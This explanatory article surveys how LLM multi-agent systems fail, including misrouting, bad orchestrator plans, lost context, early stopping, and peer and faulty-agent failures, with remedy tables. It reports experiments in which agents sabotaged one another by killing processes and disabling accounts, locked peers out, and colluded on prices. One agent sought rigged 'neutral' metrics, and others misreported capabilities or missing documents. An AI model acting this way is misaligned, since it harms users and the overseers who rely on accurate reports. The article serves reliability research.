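Misrouting is hard to notice because the wrong agent usually still answers. *OrchestraBench* (2026), a test of orchestrators, calls these failures silent because the answer is plausible. If the locked-out customer's message goes to billing, the billing agent may write a sensible paragraph about resetting passwords without looking at the account. The trace contains no error, so a dashboard that counts errors will record a success.

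A coordinator can also fail to pass a query to any agent. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which classifies problems developers report, quotes a user of the CrewAI toolkit whose manager agent didn't seem to delegate the query.

A wrong plan does more damage than a wrong result from one worker because every worker receives the plan. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers inserted an error into a supervised team built with LangGraph, another toolkit. The error spread through the whole system when it started with the supervisor, but spread at a rate of only 9.7% when it started with a worker, because the supervisor filtered the workers' mistakes well and nothing filtered its own. In the support customer's case, an orchestrator that writes "the customer placed two orders" into every instruction could lead billing to look for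 a second order and account access to ignore the fraud check.

Failures caused by summaries are harder to notice, because a worker can't tell when the orchestrator has left out a fact it needs. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 29,000 runs, tested a close equivalent by dropping, delaying and damaging messages between agents. About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. A shortened message looks normal and doesn't cause the timeout that a lost one might.

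An orchestrator that loses track of what earlier attempts established may assign the same work again. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* describes this as a cause of both loops and early stopping. It also describes how the problem can begin with a worker's error. A capable orchestrator often detects the error and rearranges the tasks, but every repair adds to its context, which makes the next choice harder. Some failures that look like bad orchestration may therefore have started with an unreliable tool.

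A system can stop too early because of a bug or because of the model's judgement. One developer in the study of reported problems found that a chain of agents in Flowise, a visual toolkit, stopped after the first agent without running the others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs of recent agents, including Claude Code and Codex, in which each agent worked for a different person or company and held private information. Lead agents routinely submitted the final work before the agents they had contacted replied, and did so more often in larger teams. Some submitted reports listed documents as "not provided" even though another agent, which the lead had never contacted, had them.

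An orchestrator is also a single point of failure. If it crashes, none of the workers can choose what happens next, even if they are still running. If each call to the orchestrator's model fails 1% of the time, about 18% of 20-round runs would hit at least one failure (1 − 0.99²⁰). Retrying each failed call once would reduce this to about 0.2% if the failures were independent, but an immediate retry would also fail during a ten-minute outage.

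| Failure | Sign in the trace | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | The chosen agent answers without calling any relevant tool, or the customer repeats the question | Let specialists return a task as "not mine", and require a tool result before they answer |
| Wrong plan | Several instructions contain the same claim, and no tool result supports it | Have one worker check the claim before the others start, and send every worker the original request |
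| Context lost in a summary | A number or condition from an earlier message is missing from the next instruction | Put essential details in required fields, and let the worker look them up at the source |
| Repeated assignment | One worker gets nearly the same instruction twice and returns nearly the same result | Have code detect the repetition and force a different agent, tool or plan |
| Early stopping | The final reply comes while a request is open or an agent is still working | Have code hold the reply until each request is resolved, or until the reply states what is still open |
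| Outage | The trace ends after a worker's result, with no further scheduling decision | Save the state after every step, and have a separate program restart the orchestrator from there |

Most of these remedies work better outside the orchestrator, because a model that has lost track of the task is bad at detecting that it has. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a separate layer that monitors the run, estimates what kind of failure has occurred, chooses a repair and checks the result before the run continues. The layer has a fixed budget for repairs, because repeated recovery attempts can themselves become a loop.

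### Detecting a failing orchestrator

Besides blaming orchestrators for most failures, *Recognize Your Orchestrator* proposes a way to measure when one is in trouble. At each step, the orchestrator's choice has a probability for every worker. The scheduling entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If the support orchestrator is certain to call billing, *H* is 0. If it is equally likely to call billing, account access or refunds, *H* is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

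The study models the average entropy over a run as

*H*(*t*) = *A*e^(−γ*t*) sin(ω*t* + φ) + β ln(*t* + 1) + *H*₀

The first term is uncertainty about the task, which swings up and down and then fades as the work gets done. The second is uncertainty from the growing context, which keeps rising, but more and more slowly. *H*₀ is a constant for randomness that is always present. A high *A* means a lot of early uncertainty, and a high β means a long history confuses the orchestrator more.

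Replacing the workers' results with clean, correct evidence lowered *A* from 3.16 to 0.49, while inserting misleading signals raised it to 9.85. Models with high early uncertainty or rapid switching also tended to make bad second choices. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy, for example, fell from 92% at the first step to 22% at the second.

The equation's close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because an equation with six adjustable numbers would fit many patterns across the six steps in the main analysis. The main results also compare models, which doesn't establish that a rise in entropy predicts which individual runs will fail.

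Entropy would miss some failures. An orchestrator that keeps calling the billing agent with complete confidence has an entropy of zero. Entropy would also raise false alarms, since a customer who reports a double charge and a failed login gives the orchestrator two equally good first choices. A developer could investigate when entropy is high and add a simple check for repeated instructions.

The same study found that more reasoning could make an orchestrator worse. Switching GPT-5 from a high reasoning setting to a low one cut its token use by about 69% and raised its rate of correct steps from 25.1% to 30.2%. The researchers think the model's own reasoning crowds out the workers' reports and the original instructions. Newer models may handle this better, but the result is a good reason to test a lower setting before paying for more reasoning.

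### When peers fail

A peer network has no orchestrator that can crash or spread a bad plan, but it also has no agent assigned to notice when work stalls. A transfer loop, for example, can continue until it reaches the cap on transfers. Shekkizhar and colleagues found a related loop in which some agents kept asking another agent for information after being told it was unavailable. In teams that gained members over time, these inquiries could spread and prevent the team from ever submitting anything.

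The opposite failure is that no agent takes the task. Agents in the same study could list their peers and see what each offered, yet they often contacted none of them. The wording of the task mattered most. The lead agent usually asked for a missing document if the task named the agent that held it, but otherwise tended to write without it. A support agent told to "resolve the customer's problem" might likewise never contact the account access agent, even when it can see that agent's description.

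An agent may also turn down work that it can do. One agent could fetch web pages with shell scripts but reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off. The other agents accepted this and didn't try again. In all the runs they studied, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking a peer's factual claim against a source.

### Many copies of the same agent

Peers that run on the same model can also fail because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of Claude agents. In the largest, between 10 and 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository.

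Anthropic tried three prompts. One told the agents to form teams, another specified teams such as programming, art and play-testing, and a third made one agent the "CEO" and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompt made little difference, and every version produced a bad game with a baffling interface and a pace people couldn't follow.

This is only weak evidence against central control. The CEO's authority came from a prompt, whereas an orchestrator's workers can't act until it calls them. Anthropic also attributes the poor games partly to the models' taste, which dividing the work better wouldn't fix.

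The choice of model mattered much more. Anthropic measured how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) the group accepted and how much the agents worked on one another's files.

| Model | Pull requests accepted | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, and a smaller share in larger groups | Agents changed the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
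| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Little, because agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | A relatively large amount |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980, but both closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by avoiding collaboration. A group can therefore have a high acceptance rate even when its agents are barely working together.

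In an early version of this experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have talked to one another first, but agents with similar projects still ran into similar problems.

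Identical choices do more harm when the agents share a limited resource. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, which is more than 20,000 requests per accepted job. Asking this often made sense for each agent if the others asked less often, but none of them did. Limiting how often each agent could ask would have helped more than using a better model.

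Agents that should compete can also settle on the same strategy. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. An auction for tasks depends on agents making different bids, so it could have the same problem if all the bidders run on one model.

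Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and often different models. The support agents already have different instructions and tools, so they are less likely than 30 copies with one prompt to behave identically.

### Facts that never reach the group

A group of peers can hold all the information it needs and still choose wrongly. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, while each agent held some of the decisive facts that the others lacked. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

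Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence well enough, and the failure came from the discussion. Agents either didn't mention what only they had seen or didn't press the point once a consensus had formed.

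*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar case in forecasting, where agents criticised one another's estimates and the group abandoned a correct minority view. In the support system, the billing and refunds agents might agree that a charge is a duplicate while only the account access agent has a record that the customer confirmed both payments by text message.

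Telling agents to trust one another more would help here but hurt elsewhere. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. No single level of trust lets an agent both doubt an unreliable scout and listen to a lone peer with a decisive fact. Checking each claim against its source would let it do both, where it has access to the source.

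### Conflicting goals

Agents may also receive instructions that they can't all carry out. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same Python program and told each, without mentioning the other copies, to rewrite it in a different language. It ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work, for example by stopping processes and disabling accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that every agent agreed to. In many truces, agents removed their harmful code, left apologies and asked for a person to step in. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or didn't end.

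A truce between agents can come late and still leave users without what they asked for. Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up their assignments. Two of the three users would presumably have preferred to be asked at the start. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust.

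A milder conflict could arise in customer support if the refunds agent has instructions to limit payouts and another agent has instructions to keep customers from leaving. The refunds agent might keep cancelling credits that the other agent issues.

| Failure | Sign in the trace | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer loop | The same agents alternate, with no new result or user message in between | Allow a return only with new information, and send the case to a person at the cap |
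| Nobody takes the task | A task stays unclaimed, or the reply lists something as missing that an uncontacted agent has | Give every task a default owner and a deadline |
| Duplicate work | Agents open the same files or run the same searches soon after they start | Use exclusive claims, and start agents one after another |
| Conflicting actions | Agents repeatedly undo one another's changes | Give each shared resource one owner, enforce this through permissions, and refer conflicting instructions to a person |
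| Early consensus | The group keeps its first opinion, and a fact that only one agent has never comes up | Have every agent write down its facts before any of them gives an opinion |

Several of these remedies bring back some central control, such as a default owner or a program that grants claims. That program can be much simpler than an orchestrator because it doesn't need to interpret the work.

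### A swarm that found more

Anthropic also reports a case in which a large group of peers did well. It gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities, compared with 21 found by independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

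The gap is much smaller after adjusting for token use and search area. The group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million, so the group found about ten vulnerabilities per million tokens and the independent agents about three. Roughly half of the group's findings came from outside the core directories, where the independent agents were not allowed to search. Within the core directories, the group found about five per million. Because the independent agents had only 21 findings, their true rate could be anywhere from about two to five per million, so Anthropic's description of the two methods as comparable seems fair.

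The two methods found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities. The group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens, and running both methods would find more than either alone. Some of the group's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to become a bigger advantage in future. The search also avoided most of the failures in the game experiment, because an agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil the other agents' work.

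### One faulty agent

Other agents in a system may catch an unreliable agent's errors or pass them on. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* by making one agent at a time produce subtle mistakes in six systems. Later tests introduced other kinds of fault and got quite different results.

| Test | Fault | Hierarchical or central | Flat or peer | Sequential |
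|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One agent makes subtle mistakes | Performance falls by 5.5% | Falls by 10.5% | Falls by 23.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | A message is lost, late or damaged | 3.2% of tasks succeed | 53.0% succeed | 3.3% succeed |
| *PANDA* | At least one agent crashes | None completed (Magentic-One) | None completed (AgentNet) | Not tested |

Hierarchy did best in Huang and colleagues' test because an agent at the top, such as a judge, received several agents' attempts at the same task and could compare them. In a sequence, each agent receives only the previous one's work. The three structures ranked in the same order with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old, but the size of the gaps is uncertain because, on three of the four kinds of task, the sequential and flat results each came from a single system.

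The faulty agent in the hierarchical systems was also never the one at the top, and a hierarchy protects less well against a bad leader than against bad workers. In two other systems, Huang and colleagues found that a faulty agent did more damage when it gave instructions than when it carried them out. MetaGPT scored 22.0 on programming tasks with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer.

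In Zhou and colleagues' test, the hierarchy did almost as badly as the sequence. Nearly all of the flat design's advantage came when one agent's evidence failed to reach the agent that makes the final decision. In those cases, the flat design's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher, because the deciding agent could get the evidence by another route. When the lost message was an instruction or a tool result, the designs differed by less than one point. In a matched comparison, switching to the flat design made 19% to 27% of the failed runs succeed, while switching to a different LLM did so for less than 5%.

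The successful designs all have a second source of information, either another agent's attempt or another copy of the evidence. A developer can add one to any design. If the refunds agent reads the payment system's record as well as billing's message, it can still act correctly when the transaction number is missing from the message. The second source must be separate from the first, though. Zhou and colleagues found that recovery failed when the same fault reached every route.

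When an agent crashes, a second source doesn't restart the work. *PANDA* (2026) presents a peer-led system designed to survive crashes, and its tests made at least one agent crash in every task. Neither Magentic-One nor AgentNet completed any of the tasks. AgentNet's agents had no way to take over from one that had crashed. The tests used a 50% chance of a crash at each step, which is far harsher than normal use, but the result is still a reason not to assume, as Qi and colleagues do, that peer control is more resilient. When the fault was instead an agent that always returned irrelevant search results, the *PANDA* system replaced it with a healthy agent from its list. Magentic-One had no way to do this.

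Huang and colleagues also tested two ways to catch mistakes. One instructs every agent to challenge the messages it receives, and the other adds an inspector agent that reads and corrects all messages. In a sequential programming team, a faulty agent cut accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%, and using both methods brought it back to 75.0%. The harm came from subtle mistakes. Obvious ones sometimes improved the results, because an agent that asked for a correction got an older error fixed as well.

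Attackers can exploit the same weaknesses, so a company should limit how much harm any one agent's messages can cause, even if it trusts all its agents.

A developer can find many of these problems before customers do by causing them on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tests that delay an agent, crash it mid-task or make it return a false result. Each test has an expected response, such as a retry or a new assignment. For the support system, one test could crash the refunds agent just after it returns the $40, then check that the customer gets a confirmation and only one refund. Another could delete the transaction number from billing's message. The system passes if the refunds agent looks up the number or asks for it, and fails if the agent just picks one of the two charges.
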